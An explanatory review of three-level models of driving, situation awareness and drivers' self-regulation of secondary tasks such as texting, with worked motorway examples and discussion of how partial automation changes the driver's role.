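# Three-level models of driver situation awareness and self-regulation in partially automated driving

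## The driving task, situation awareness and levels of automation

Driver researchers use three-level models to describe how people decide to do something else while driving and how they keep track of the road while doing it. One such model, the planning, decision and control model, was developed from simulator studies of manual driving in Würzburg, Germany. Its three levels are the driver's general policy on such activities, the choice made in a given situation, and the monitoring during the activity. Researchers have since applied the model to partially automated cars, which steer and control their speed but require the driver to supervise at all times.

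An everyday example introduces most of the terms. A driver is travelling on a motorway at 120 km/h in a car that keeps itself in the middle of its lane and at a set distance behind a van. A friend messages to ask when the driver will arrive. A few hundred metres ahead, a lorry is on a slip road that joins the motorway. Typing a reply would be a secondary task, which is any activity not needed for driving. The car covers about 67 metres for every two seconds the driver looks at the phone.

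### Three levels of the driving task

In 1985 the psychologist John Michon divided the driving task into three levels, which Rauch (2009) describes in *Ein verhaltensbasiertes Messmodell zur Erfassung von Situationsbewusstsein im Fahrkontext*, a Würzburg dissertation on measuring drivers' situation awareness. At the strategic level, which has the longest time scale, drivers choose a route and decide when to travel. At the tactical level, they carry out manoeuvres such as overtaking, turning or swerving, which take seconds. At the operational level, they correct small errors in lane position, speed and distance within milliseconds.

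For a driver on the motorway, choosing that road was a strategic decision, and moving left to make room for a lorry would be a tactical one. The operational task is to make the constant small corrections that keep the car in its lane, which the car does itself in this example.

The time scales are approximate. In *What Drives Distraction?*, Lee, Regan and Young give wider ranges: milliseconds to seconds for operational control, seconds to minutes for tactical, and minutes to weeks for strategic. They apply the levels to the competing activity as well as to driving. A driver controls exposure to demanding situations at the strategic level, the timing of tasks at the tactical level, and the attention each task gets at the operational level.

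Their worked example is a crash in a car without automation. Sam drives out of a city while scrolling through playlists on a music player. A car merges abruptly in front of him. He begins to slow down to widen the gap, then goes back to the list. He scrolls past the playlist he wants and keeps looking at the player. The car ahead brakes suddenly and Sam hits it.

The operational explanation is that the player took visual attention Sam needed for the road. The tactical explanation is that the overshoot made the task longer than he expected and kept him from adjusting his speed and distance. The strategic explanation is that he chose to look for music on a demanding stretch of road. Lee and colleagues treat all three as equally valid and point out that each suggests a different remedy. Their example also shows how a problem at one level can lead to a problem at another, since a slip of the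 finger led to a problem of timing.

### Situation awareness

Whether it is safe to answer the message depends on what the driver knows about the traffic. This knowledge is usually called situation awareness, a concept that came to driving from aviation. Mica Endsley's 1988 definition, which Rauch calls the most common, has three parts: perception "of the elements in the environment within a volume of time and space", comprehension of what those elements mean, and projection of "their status in the near future".

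For the driver on the motorway, perception means seeing the lorry, the van and the cars in the mirror. Comprehension means realising that the lorry and the van will reach the end of the slip road at about the same time, which a driver could miss even after seeing every vehicle. Projection means expecting the van to brake in a few seconds.

Comprehension and projection draw on experience. Baumann, Rösler and Krems (2007), in *Situation Awareness and Secondary Task Performance While Driving*, use the example of a traffic light turning yellow. At first, the light prompts two incompatible interpretations, either to slow down and stop or to speed up and get across. Knowing that police watch the junction strengthens the first interpretation and suppresses the second. In familiar situations, drivers form expectations about what comes next as they interpret what is happening. According to Lee and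 colleagues, drivers react 750 milliseconds faster to an expected event than to an unexpected one.

A secondary task may impair some parts of situation awareness more than others. Baumann and colleagues had 19 people drive on a simulated motorway, either with no extra task or while listening to a text, asking a speech system about train times, or writing on a handheld computer. They stopped the simulation without warning and asked how many cars were in a particular place. For the left lane behind the car, 72% of answers were correct with no extra task, 58% with writing and 55% with the speech system. For the right lane ahead, 75% were correct both with writing and with no extra task. Peripheral vision and short glances may have been enough to monitor the road in front, whereas drivers have to check a mirror for the traffic behind and then remember it. The study was small, and the tasks did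 not differ significantly when the researchers pooled all the positions, so the evidence for this pattern is weak. Still, it suggests that a driver who is typing might keep track of the van ahead but lose track of the car coming up in the left lane.

Endsley treats situation awareness as a separate stage before decision and action, so a person can understand a situation well and still choose badly, or understand it poorly and come to no harm. For example, a driver may know exactly what the lorry ahead is about to do and still start typing.

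Rauch quotes John Flach's 1995 warning about a circular argument in which an investigator infers from a wrong response that someone lost situation awareness, then uses that loss to explain the response. The objection seems right. The concept can still be useful, but evidence about a driver's awareness has to come from somewhere other than the error it is meant to explain.

### Self-regulation

Research on self-regulation examines what drivers do with their awareness. Drivers self-regulate when they adjust their secondary tasks, or their driving, to the demands of the road, whether intentionally or unintentionally. Christina Rudin-Brown distinguished three forms of self-regulation, using names borrowed from Michon. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (Ebel, Berger and colleagues, 2022) summarises the forms and the evidence for each.

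Strategic self-regulation works over minutes or longer and often stays the same for a whole trip. Some drivers report never taking up a secondary task in heavy traffic, in bad weather or at night. Others pull over to use the phone, which is also strategic self-regulation because they are choosing not to combine the task with driving.

Tactical self-regulation is the decision to take up a particular task in a particular situation. Drivers make it within seconds and keep revising it. A driver on the motorway might leave the phone alone until a lorry has merged.

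Operational self-regulation begins once the driver is busy with a secondary task. The driver can adjust the driving, by slowing down or leaving a larger gap, or adjust the secondary task, by putting the phone down for a moment when traffic gets heavier. Partial automation makes the driving harder to adjust. Because the car holds the speed and the gap, a driver who wants more margin has to change a setting or take over, while the typing and looking remain easy to adjust.

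The evidence that drivers self-regulate as the scheme suggests is mixed. Many of the studies that Ebel and colleagues review found fewer phone tasks at high speed and in sharp turns. But Horrey and Lesch found that drivers who were well aware of the demands ahead mostly continued with the task anyway. In work by Carsten and others, drivers dropped easy tasks when the road became harder but continued with demanding ones, roughly the opposite of what one would want. Liang and others found that drivers avoided starting a task just before the road became more demanding, but did not postpone it when demand was already high. Good awareness therefore does not guarantee good self-regulation, and the two need to be measured separately.

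Michon and Rudin-Brown use these words differently, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Overtaking is part of the tactical driving task in Michon's sense, while deciding whether to type now is tactical self-regulation in Rudin-Brown's, even if the car stays in its lane.

### Levels of automation and the driver's duty

The numbered levels of automation come from SAE J3016, an engineering standard also published by the international standards body ISO. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021) has six levels, from 0 to 5. Only levels 0 to 3 are needed here, and they are easiest to tell apart by what the person in the driver's seat must do. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, reproduces SAE's chart of these duties.

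At Level 0 (no driving automation), the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brief help, such as automatic emergency braking. At Level 1 (driver assistance), a feature controls either the steering, as in lane centring, or the speed, as in adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead. At Level 2 (partial automation), the car controls both at the same time, but the driver's duty is the same as at Level 1. According to PAVE, the person in the seat is still driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands not steering, and must supervise constantly and step in as needed.

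The driver's duty changes at Level 3, conditional automation. The car drives without supervision in set conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam, and the driver must take over when the car signals a takeover request. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety agency NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "you drive, you monitor", while at Level 3 the system drives and the driver must be available. At Levels 4 and 5 nobody in the car has to take over.

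The ISO/SAE standard assigns a level to the feature in use, not to the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on the motorway, Level 0 in town and, in some models, Level 3 in a traffic jam. The level describes the role the design gives the driver, whatever the driver actually does. In the standard's example, someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. Likewise, a Level 2 feature remains at Level 2 when the driver types on a phone for half a minute.

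Level 2 is the hard case because the driver stops controlling the car but has to keep supervising it. At Level 1 the driver still manages steering or speed. At Level 3 the driver may look away, and the design allows time to take over again. For example, Schnebelen, Charron and Mars (2021), in *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, simulated a Level 3 car that gave 45 seconds' notice before the end of the automated stretch and 8 seconds' notice after a sudden fault such as a loss of sensors. A Level 2 driver cannot count on any notice and must be ready to act immediately, because the car may fail to detect a lorry or respond to it wrongly.

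Michon's levels help to explain what drivers stop doing when the car takes over. In manual driving, looking and steering form one loop, and Schnebelen and colleagues cite a finding that eye movements typically precede the matching wheel movements by about 800 milliseconds. Once the car steers, drivers have no practical need to coordinate their gaze with the steering. Even those who have no secondary task and are told to watch the road then tend to look further ahead and neglect the stretch just in front of the car. At Level 3, a driver who stops watching for a long time also drops out of the tactical loop.

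However, Level 2 takes over only part of the operational level if that level includes monitoring. Rauch counts continuous scanning of the surroundings as operational work, alongside steering and speed control. A legal wording listed in Law Insider's *Entire dynamic driving task definition* also puts monitoring the road among the operational aspects of driving. On this reading, the car steers and controls speed while the driver still has to monitor the road, without the activity that used to keep their eyes where they were needed. A driver who also stops monitoring is out of the loop, meaning that they neither control the car nor adequately monitor the situation.

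### Several schemes with similar names

The literature uses "level" for all of these schemes, which makes them easy to confuse. Endsley numbers the parts of her model, so "level 2" can mean comprehension of a traffic situation or partial automation. *Three Levels of Situation Awareness in Driving with Secondary Tasks*, a 2013 article by the Würzburg researchers Schömig and Metz, uses the word for planning, decision and control, not for Endsley's three levels. Rudin-Brown's forms share their names with Michon's levels, but their content is closer to the Würzburg model. It is safest to call Endsley's levels by name and keep the numbers for automation.

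| Scheme | What it divides | Its levels | On the motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michon's hierarchy | The work of driving | Strategic, tactical, operational | Choosing the route; moving left for the lorry; staying in the lane |
| Endsley's situation awareness | The driver's grasp of the traffic | Perception, comprehension, projection | Seeing the lorry; realising it will meet the van; expecting the van to brake |
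| Planning, decision and control model | The handling of a secondary task | Planning, decision, control | A general policy on messages; whether to answer now; short looks at the road while typing |
| Rudin-Brown's self-regulation | Adjustments to the demands of the road | Strategic, tactical, operational | Never typing in heavy traffic; waiting until the lorry has merged; pausing mid-message |
| Levels of automation | The roles of driver and car | Numbers 0 to 5 | Level 2: the car steers and keeps its distance, the driver supervises |

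## How the planning, decision and control model works

Rauch developed the planning, decision and control model in her dissertation and returned to it, under the name Schömig, in the 2013 article with Barbara Metz. She was mainly interested in situation awareness and used secondary tasks to observe it. A driver who can choose whether to answer a message has to judge the traffic first, and what the driver does next reflects that judgement.

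### Situation awareness as a control function

Rauch starts from the idea that drivers choose an action for the result they anticipate, and that they get good at predicting results with experience. But these predictions are reliable only while conditions stay the same. For example, a driver may pull out to pass a lorry just as a car behind also starts to overtake. The manoeuvre will no longer end as planned, but the only sign of this is in the mirror, while the driver is watching the lorry.

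Concentrating on the expected course of events makes such signs easier to miss. In a 2004 study that Rauch cites, Crundall, Shenton and Underwood had drivers deliberately follow another car. They watched that car closely, paid less attention to pedestrians and broke more traffic rules, for example by failing to give way.

Rauch therefore adds a second process, which she calls safeguarding the action. While carrying out a plan, the driver keeps looking for signs that it is about to stop working. This takes more knowledge than the plan itself. The driver has to know how the situation will most likely develop, what would make that development unlikely, and where the first evidence of a change would appear. Some of that evidence concerns things the driver cannot see yet, such as what lies beyond the crest of a hill.

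A comparison loop connects the two processes. A driver forms an intention, such as getting home safely and telling a friend when they will arrive. The driver ranks the tasks by their urgency and their importance to that intention, and expects events to go a certain way under that ranking. The driver then compares the expected course of events with the actual one. If they agree, the driver keeps the ranking and can shield the top task from anything irrelevant. If they differ, or look likely to differ soon, the driver changes the ranking and switches tasks. Rauch regards this switch as a deliberate decision, unlike a reflex response to a sudden noise.

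On this view, situation awareness is the control function that keeps the ranking of tasks in line with the circumstances. It has to balance shielding the current task against staying open to other cues. A driver who shields the task too well will brake for the end of a queue without noticing a car coming up fast behind, when swerving would have been better. Being open to every cue, however, makes it hard to finish any task.

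This differs from Endsley's account, in which a driver who sees brake lights ahead and keeps typing may have understood the situation but chosen badly. Rauch treats the failure to change priorities as a sign of poor awareness. Her version has a practical advantage, because putting the phone down suggests that the driver understood the brake lights, whereas a glance at them shows only where the driver was looking. Its disadvantage is that a driver may understand the lights but keep typing because the message is urgent, and behaviour alone does not distinguish that driver from one who failed to understand.

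### Distraction and turning away

Rauch uses two German words, *Ablenkung* and *Abwendung*, for different ways a driver's attention can leave the road. English speakers tend to call both "distraction".

*Ablenkung*, or distraction in the narrow sense, has an external cause, such as a warning tone or a ringing phone, that draws the driver's attention by reflex. The driver has little control over when this happens or how long it lasts, and must deal with the interruption and the road more or less at once. In *Abwendung*, or turning away, the driver initiates the other task, such as looking for a radio station or unwrapping a sandwich. The driver can therefore choose when to begin, stop, and alternate between the task and the road.

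The distinction helps explain why experiments regularly find that phoning and similar tasks make people drive much worse, yet phone use was behind only 1–2% of crashes in the figures that Rauch cites. In most of those experiments, the researchers decided when the task began and told people to keep working at it. Drivers on real roads can wait for a quieter moment or until the car has stopped. When Stutts and colleagues analysed three hours of ordinary driving per person, they found that people did most of their reading, writing and dialling in a stationary car, although they ate, drank and adjusted the radio just as often on the move.

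Ljung Aust, in a paper on the carmaker Volvo's website, makes a similar comparison for all secondary tasks together. They take up about 25–30% of driving time but feature in only 18–22% of crashes. At face value, an hour of driving with a secondary task produces about 50–85% as many crashes as an hour without one. Ljung Aust suggests that crash databases miss many cases or that some tasks protect drivers. A third possibility, which fits Rauch's argument better, is that drivers choose easy stretches of road for their secondary tasks, where there would have been fewer crashes anyway. The totals cannot show how much each explanation contributes, so they are weak evidence that drivers choose well.

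Distraction and turning away are also harder to separate in practice than on paper. A ringing phone is a distraction, and answering it is a choice to turn away. But Nowakowski, Friedman and Green found that drivers answered within one to four seconds, even when the road was demanding and the researchers had told them to put safety first. A phone call can therefore begin as a distraction and become a turning away with little time for a decision in between.

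Rauch built her model for turning away, since only there does the driver have something to decide.

### Planning

A driver's general policy on secondary tasks might be to do only those that seem harmless, or to use the phone only at red lights. Such policies apply for at least minutes and often for years.

In a survey of 2,128 people by Thulin and Gustafsson, 10% took no calls while driving, 25% made none and 30% always stopped to phone. Boyle and Vanderwolf asked people who used the phone on the road how they dialled. A third dialled while moving, 41% waited for a brief halt and 23% pulled over to dial.

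A driver's policy depends partly on temperament and partly on belief. Rauch lists the driver's general attitude, type of driving and appetite for risk, along with opinions about how dangerous particular tasks are in particular places. Age also matters. In work by Lerner and Boyd, younger drivers rated every task as less risky than older drivers did and were more willing to do it.

A policy can fail because it rests on a false belief, typically that a task is safer than it is or that the driver is better than other people at combining it with driving. Another failure is having no policy. A driver who has never thought about the matter has to decide on the spot each time the phone buzzes.

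### Decision

If the policy allows a secondary task, the driver has to decide within seconds whether to start it in the current situation, for how long, and when to break it off. Rauch describes this as a judgement about the near future, because a driver who looks away can't follow the situation continuously and has to fill the gaps from memory and expectation. The driver should start only if the situation is stable, undemanding and likely to develop as expected, as on a straight road with a clear view but not in a series of bends.

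Part of the judgement is whether there is enough time for the task. The driver estimates how long it will be until something requires a response. For a fixed point such as a bend, this is the distance divided by the car's speed; for another vehicle, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. From this, the driver works out the latest moment to begin braking or steering. The driver also estimates how long the task will take and allows for the time needed to get back into driving after looking up. The time available for the task is the time between now and the latest safe return to driving.

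Drivers seem able to do parts of this sum by feel, though nobody does it consciously. Van der Horst found in 1984 that, in good visibility, people were very good at judging when they had to start braking to avoid a collision. But they were watching the road, and drivers judge distance and speed less well when they see the road only in brief glances. Estimating how long the secondary task will take depends on knowing the device. Drivers know how long it takes to change the destination on a menu they have used a hundred times, but can only guess in a hire car.

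Good decisions depend mainly on experience and visible cues. Experienced drivers have seen more situations unfold, so they can imagine more ways the current one might develop. But they still need visible cues to anticipate a hazard. If a broken-down car is hidden just beyond a crest, a sensible driver may conclude that the road is clear and start typing.

A wrong decision affects more than timing, because the driver picks out what is relevant before looking away and keeps checking those things afterwards. A driver who decides that only the van ahead matters will keep checking the van and may miss a pedestrian at the kerb, however often they look up. Rauch concludes that people drive by their mental picture of the scene and how it will develop, and that looking at the road more often helps little if that picture is wrong.

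Some evidence suggests that driving conditions affect these decisions less than the model implies. Lerner and Boyd had 88 people drive their own cars through various situations and asked at each point how willing they would be to do a secondary task. Willingness depended more on the task than on the driving situation. In their focus groups, how much people wanted to do the task had the strongest influence, followed by what the task involved, and then driving conditions. Participants only reported their willingness, and they may be more careful in practice. Still, Rauch lists the role of motivation among the questions her work leaves open, and it is an important question for a model in which the decision is supposed to reflect the driver's understanding of the traffic.

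### Control

While busy with the task, the driver monitors the road through occasional control glances, short looks back to check that the situation is developing as expected. Each glance lasts a fraction of a second, so this level works in milliseconds. If the situation is as expected, the driver returns to the task. If not, the driver can slow down or correct the steering, or interrupt the task and reassess the situation before resuming it.

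According to a 1988 model by Wierwille, drivers accept looking away for about 1.5 seconds between these checks. After that they begin to feel uneasy and look up, whether or not they have finished reading. A harder task leads to more glances but hardly changes their length. Victor, Blomberg and Zelinsky compared six tasks and found that reading a text message took about 25 seconds, with some 14 glances at the phone that added up to about 15 seconds. The other tasks took two to four glances. In their 2003 guidelines, American car manufacturers set somewhat higher limits for in-car displays, at 2 seconds for a single glance and 20 seconds in total for a task.

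The looks back at the road are shorter. Rassl measured an average of 0.67 seconds on real roads and concluded that less than a second was enough to take in the traffic. Rauch strongly doubts this and expects drivers to check only the part of the scene that seems most relevant to them. Rauch's view is more plausible, because two-thirds of a second may be enough to confirm that a van is still where it should be but is very little time to discover something the driver had not thought of.

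Even the van's position may be hard for a driver to check. Zheng and colleagues briefly blanked out a simulated road and moved a vehicle while it was hidden. People often missed a 30% change in its position and did not reliably notice a change until it reached about 60%, although they readily spotted a change of colour. The researchers suggest that people remember distances only roughly, as near, middling or far, and need to keep looking to judge them more finely.

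How well control works depends mostly on the design of the task and how drivers divide their attention. Control glances are easier when drivers can pause the task at any point and resume it later. A mentally demanding task makes these glances less effective, because the driver may look at the road without recognising what is there. Victor distinguishes vision for guiding action, which distraction impairs little, from vision for identifying things, which it impairs considerably. A distracted driver may therefore stay in lane while losing track of what the other traffic is doing.

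Control can fail because the driver looks at the road too little or looks at the wrong things. Metz, Schömig and Krüger (2011), in *Attention during visual secondary tasks in driving*, traced collisions in a driving simulator to both problems. They need different remedies, because a display that needs shorter glances might help a driver who looks up too rarely but does nothing for one who focused on the wrong hazard before starting the secondary task.

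Awareness and secondary tasks thus affect each other. At the decision level, awareness determines whether the driver takes up a task, and at the control level, the task uses attention and memory that awareness needs. The motorway experiment by Baumann and colleagues examined only the second effect, because the researchers assigned the tasks. It did not test whether the participants would have chosen to write on a handheld computer at that moment.

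### The cascade and its links to driving

Rauch arranges the levels as a cascade, in which the outcome at one level determines whether the driver reaches the next. A driver who never texts at the wheel has no decision to make when a message arrives, and a driver who decides to wait makes no control glances. Researchers can therefore observe control glances only in drivers who chose to do the task at both the planning and decision levels, and these may well be the less cautious drivers.

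The control level can also lead back to the decision level. When a control glance reveals something unexpected and the driver breaks off the secondary task, the driver must make a new decision about when to resume. Rauch could not establish how much of this drivers plan in advance. An observer cannot tell whether someone who stops typing just before a bend planned to do so from the start, which would be good planning, or noticed the bend coming and stopped then, which would be good monitoring.

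Each level also has a two-way link with the matching part of the driving task, in Michon's division into strategic, tactical and operational:

- A driver may build a break into the journey in order to make calls. Conversely, the choice of route may decide what the driver does along the way, for instance if the driver phones only on motorways.
- Drivers do not usually take up a secondary task while overtaking. Conversely, someone who is on the phone on a motorway tends to stay in the slow lane.
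- Drivers use their lane position to tell whether they need to interrupt the task. Conversely, a control glance gives them a chance to correct their position or the gap to the car in front, within limits.

Lane position is a weak signal for drivers to rely on. If distraction impairs hazard recognition more than steering, drivers who wait for the car to drift before returning their attention to the road may wait too long. They also lose this signal when the car steers itself.

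### A message before the roadworks

An example shows how the levels fit together. A driver is travelling at 120 km/h in a car without automation, 60 metres behind a van. The driver's phone buzzes as they pass a sign announcing roadworks in 1,000 metres, with a limit of 80 km/h.

The driver did the planning long before this point, deciding not to use the phone in town but to allow short messages on a quiet motorway. Under a stricter policy, the driver would not use the phone here either, and the example would end at the planning level.

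The decision depends on how much time the driver has. At 120 km/h the car covers 33.3 metres a second, so the roadworks are 30 seconds away. Slowing to 80 km/h at a gentle 1.5 metres per second squared takes 7.4 seconds and 206 metres, so the driver has to start braking about 24 seconds after the sign. Allowing 2 seconds to put the phone down and check the traffic leaves 22 seconds for the message. Reading a text took people about 25 seconds in the comparison by Victor and colleagues, so the driver should leave it until after the roadworks. But the difference is only about 3 seconds, and a driver who expects the message to take 15 seconds will conclude that there is plenty of time.

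If the driver makes this mistake and picks up the phone, the car covers 50 metres during a 1.5-second glance at it and 67 metres during a 2-second glance (33 and 44 metres at 80 km/h). If the driver alternates 1.5-second glances at the phone with 0.7-second glances at the road, the car covers about 730 metres in the 22 seconds, 500 of them while the driver is looking down. With 2-second glances at the phone, the driver is looking down for about 540 metres. On an empty road, the longer glances do not seem to make much difference.

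They make more difference when something happens. Say the van begins to brake at 3 metres per second squared just as the driver looks down. The gap shrinks by 3.4 metres during a 1.5-second glance and by 6 metres during a 2-second glance. Both are small fractions of the 60-metre gap, well below the changes that people missed in the study by Zheng and colleagues. Assume that the driver, expecting the van to keep its speed, misses its brake lights in the 0.7-second look and goes back to the phone.

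With 1.5-second glances, the driver next looks up when the gap is 40 metres and the cars would collide in 3.6 seconds if both kept their current speeds. With 2-second glances, the gap is 27 metres and the time to collision is 1.9 seconds. In van der Horst's later experiments, people driving towards a stationary vehicle began normal braking at about 2.5 seconds to collision and hard braking at about 1.5. So an extra half-second per glance takes this driver from well before the point for normal braking to well past it.

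The deceleration rates, the 2 seconds for assessing the situation and the missed brake lights are assumptions, and other values would give other results. The example shows how an error carries over from one level to the next. The driver misjudges the length of the task, starts it with too little time, and then checks the van against an outdated expectation. The driver notices the mismatch only on the second look, then drops the phone and brakes, and would have to make a new decision before picking it up again.

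### Planning as awareness or attitude

The planning level fits poorly in a model of situation awareness. Rauch defines awareness as flexibly adjusting priorities to circumstances, but a rule such as "never text while driving" is useful because it applies whatever the circumstances. A driver who follows it does not need to compare expected with actual events. People might follow it because they fear a fine or dislike their phones, while barely understanding the traffic around them. Endsley's definition also excludes such rules, since it concerns things in the surroundings at a particular time and place.

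Rauch accepts that general policies count as situation awareness only in the widest sense. She includes them because they reflect what drivers know about their ability to compensate for a secondary task and about the risks, both in general and in specific situations. She cites a definition Pew proposed in 2000, in which a situation includes the person's goals and physical and mental resources as well as the surroundings. Knowing one's own limits is therefore part of knowing the situation.

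Some of what happens at the planning level can be described as awareness. Drivers' beliefs about their own ability are right or wrong, and researchers can check them. Horrey, Lesch and Garabet did so with 40 drivers who carried out phone tasks on a test track. The drivers' estimates of how much the phone affected them did not match their actual performance, and some estimates were lowest where the effect was greatest. A driver whose policy rests on such an error lacks awareness in a fairly ordinary sense. But an appetite for risk or a dislike of interruptions is neither accurate nor inaccurate. Calling these awareness seems to add little, because they are attitudes and would affect behaviour even in a driver who knew all the risks.

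It is also uncertain whether drivers' perception of risk shapes their behaviour or the reverse. Rauch found that some drivers who often did a particular task rated it as less risky, and she suspected that they were justifying their habits. If she is right, their opinion of the risk came after the behaviour it is meant to explain.

Schumacher summarises interviews by Huemer and Vollrath with 289 drivers at motorway service areas and in the city of Braunschweig. The drivers rated most secondary tasks as potentially dangerous but saw no danger in the specific situation. The interviews don't show whether the drivers had chosen suitable moments for the tasks or were making excuses for themselves.

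This gap between policy and practice is a good reason to keep planning as a separate level, even if much of planning is attitude. If a driver declines to text on an empty road, an observer who doesn't know that the driver never texts at the wheel might conclude that the driver overestimated the danger.

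## How levels of awareness relate to levels of the driving task

The planning, decision and control model starts from the secondary task. Researchers can also start from driving itself and ask how much perception, comprehension and projection a driver needs at the strategic, tactical and operational levels. Matthews, Bryant and colleagues (2001), in *Model for Situation Awareness and Driving*, and Ward (2000), in *Automation of task processes*, took this approach with new in-car technology in mind. For example, a navigation system supports strategic decisions, so an evaluator would check whether it helps or harms the awareness drivers need for those decisions.

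### The Matthews and Ward mappings

Kaber, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *The effect of driver cognitive abilities and distractions on situation awareness*, attribute the same mapping to both works. Higher-level goals generally require more awareness, and the part of awareness that matters most depends on the level of the goal.

| Level of driving | Awareness required, in both mappings | Example |
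|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Projection of future states | Expecting roadworks to make the trip too long |
| Tactical | A high level of comprehension | Realising that a lorry and a van will meet at the end of a slip road |
| Operational | Little awareness of any kind, because the work is largely automatic | Keeping the car in its lane |

The two works differ more in vocabulary and purpose than in the mapping. Ward calls the lowest level "control" and focuses on how automation might do harm, either by taking drivers out of the loop or by changing their behaviour in ways that cancel out its benefits. Matthews and colleagues offer a general model of drivers' goals, in which awareness has spatial, temporal, goal and system aspects. They also hold that drivers need perception, comprehension and projection for every type of goal. The table therefore shows only which levels of awareness matter most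 at each level of the driving task; a driver who is overtaking, for example, still has to see the car in the mirror.

Endsley's idea of projection concerns the near future, and the strategic row extends it to route choice. Choosing a route means predicting traffic half an hour ahead, mostly from general knowledge and traffic reports. A driver could be good at one of these kinds of prediction and bad at the other.

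### A test with a phone and a hazard

Neither work supported its mapping with measurements, so Kaber and colleagues tried to provide some. Sixteen people each drove four trips in a simulator. On two of them, they answered arithmetic questions over a hand-held phone, one every five seconds. To reach their destination within the 12 minutes allowed, they had to overtake slow vehicles where the road markings permitted. On every trip, a parked car pulled out 45 metres ahead, or 2.25 seconds away at the expected speed of 72 km/h.

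The researchers measured strategic performance by arrival time, tactical performance by the number of successful overtakes, and operational performance by lane keeping and how quickly drivers braked for the parked car. To measure awareness, they froze the simulation once before and once after this hazard and asked 12 questions each time. Four concerned perception (what colour is the traffic light?), four comprehension (do the road markings allow overtaking?) and four projection (how long until you reach the car ahead?).

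The phone clearly reduced awareness. Drivers answered 50% of the questions correctly before the hazard on trips with the phone and 65% on trips without it. After the hazard, they answered 57% and 72% correctly. With the phone, successful overtakes fell from 6.1 to 5.1 per trip, and the average trip took 21 seconds longer. Lane keeping was no worse with the phone until after the hazard, when the typical deviation was about 24 centimetres with the phone and 19 without. Braking times did not differ significantly. These results fit the mapping, since drivers who knew less about the traffic could still steer and brake about as well as they did without the phone.

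The mapping also predicts which part of awareness goes with which level of driving, but the results fit this prediction poorly. Overtaking correlated with comprehension (r = 0.47, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), but almost as strongly with perception (0.45) and projection (0.41). Drivers with better projection arrived only slightly earlier (r = −0.23), and this result was not statistically significant. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common. Projection shared about 17% of its variation with overtaking but only 5% with arrival time, the strategic measure, although the mapping pairs projection with strategic driving. Kaber and colleagues count the arrival-time result as support for the mapping, which seems generous. They also conclude that tactical driving needs the most awareness, whereas the mapping predicts that strategic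 driving does.

However, the experiment hardly tested strategic driving. The route had no turns, so drivers had no route to choose, and the main way to arrive earlier was to overtake more. In Ma and Kaber's 2007 study of navigation aids, which is more relevant, drivers with better projection made fewer navigation errors. *The Effects of In-vehicle Automation and Reliability on Driver Situation Awareness* (Ma, 2006) found that perfectly reliable directions improved awareness for strategic driving compared with unreliable ones. The strategic row of the table may therefore be right, although the 2016 experiment provides little evidence for it.

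The correlations also pool trips with and without the phone. Because the phone reduced both awareness and overtaking, the two would correlate even if neither affected the other. The significance tests treat the 64 trips as independent, although they came from only 16 people.

The operational row may hold only until a hazard occurs. Lane keeping was unrelated to awareness before the hazard, but afterwards drivers with better overall awareness kept their lane slightly better (r = −0.26 between awareness and lane deviation). Kaber and colleagues suggest that drivers steer more consciously after a hazard. Comprehension also rose after the hazard, from 55% to 66% of answers correct, but the second set of questions always came after the hazard, so drivers may have learned what to look for. Drivers with a larger working memory kept their lane better even before the hazard, which would be surprising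 if steering were fully automatic.

### What partial automation changes

According to the mapping, a Level 2 car takes over the work that needs the least awareness. Most of the tactical and strategic work stays with the driver, who still has to decide whether to move left for a merging lorry, which exit to take, and whether to use the automation on this road. Some cars can also change lanes, but Kridalukmana, Lu and Naderpour (2020) point out in *A Supportive Situation Awareness Model for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Collaborative Driving* that the driver must first give permission. The driver still has to judge whether changing lanes is a good idea.

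If the mapping is right, partial automation barely reduces the awareness a driver needs. Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019), in *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, reach a similar conclusion by counting what a newly qualified European driver must be able to do. They use Jens Rasmussen's three types of behaviour: skill-based, which runs without conscious attention; rule-based, which follows a stored procedure; and knowledge-based, which means reasoning through an unfamiliar situation. They drew their lists of abilities from a European working group on driving tests, the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and documents on advanced driver training.

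They count 128 skills, 254 rules and 65 knowledge-based behaviours for manual driving, and 114, 250 and 81 for Level 2. The total barely changes, from 447 to 445, but the driver has less routine work and more to think about. The additions include understanding how driver and car divide the work, cooperating with the system, and knowing when a secondary task is safe. The large reduction comes only at Level 3, where a driver might need as few as 43 skills if the feature worked almost everywhere.

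These numbers are rough because checking the oil counts as much as braking, and the rules include vehicle registration. Heikoop and colleagues did not test the framework on drivers, and they had to infer much of what automation changes from descriptions of the systems. Drivers of ordinary cars also already have to judge when a secondary task, such as answering the phone, is safe. Rasmussen's types do not match Michon's levels either. Overtaking is always a tactical task, but a learner may have to reason it through while an experienced driver does it by habit. Still, the direction of the change is plausible. Heikoop and colleagues add that unused skills fade, so a driver may eventually have to think about things that used to be automatic.

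Drivers might use the attention they no longer need for steering and speed to understand the traffic better, or they might stop paying attention. The mapping does not show which they will do, and studies of adaptive cruise control have had mixed results. Ma found that it improved awareness by reducing the driver's workload. Ward found clearly lower awareness but, according to Rauch, inferred it from lane keeping, giving way to others and reactions to unexpected events. If operational work needs little awareness, lane keeping is an odd way to measure awareness, because a driver could drift within the lane while understanding the traffic well.

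### Awareness held by the driver and the car

Kridalukmana and colleagues argue that a partly automated car has a kind of situation awareness too, because it detects other vehicles, assesses risks and predicts what will happen. They compare the driver and car with existing models of teams. Team members may have separate tasks in separate places, work in the same place but need different information, or have overlapping goals and so need some of the same information. In each case, members also have their own goals.

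When a car steers for its driver, everything it is designed to achieve, such as keeping a safe gap, is already one of the driver's goals. The researchers therefore propose a "supportive" model, in which the car's goals are a subset of the driver's. As a result, the surroundings relevant to the car and the information it needs about them are also subsets of the driver's. For example, both driver and car need the distance to the van ahead, though they get it by different means.

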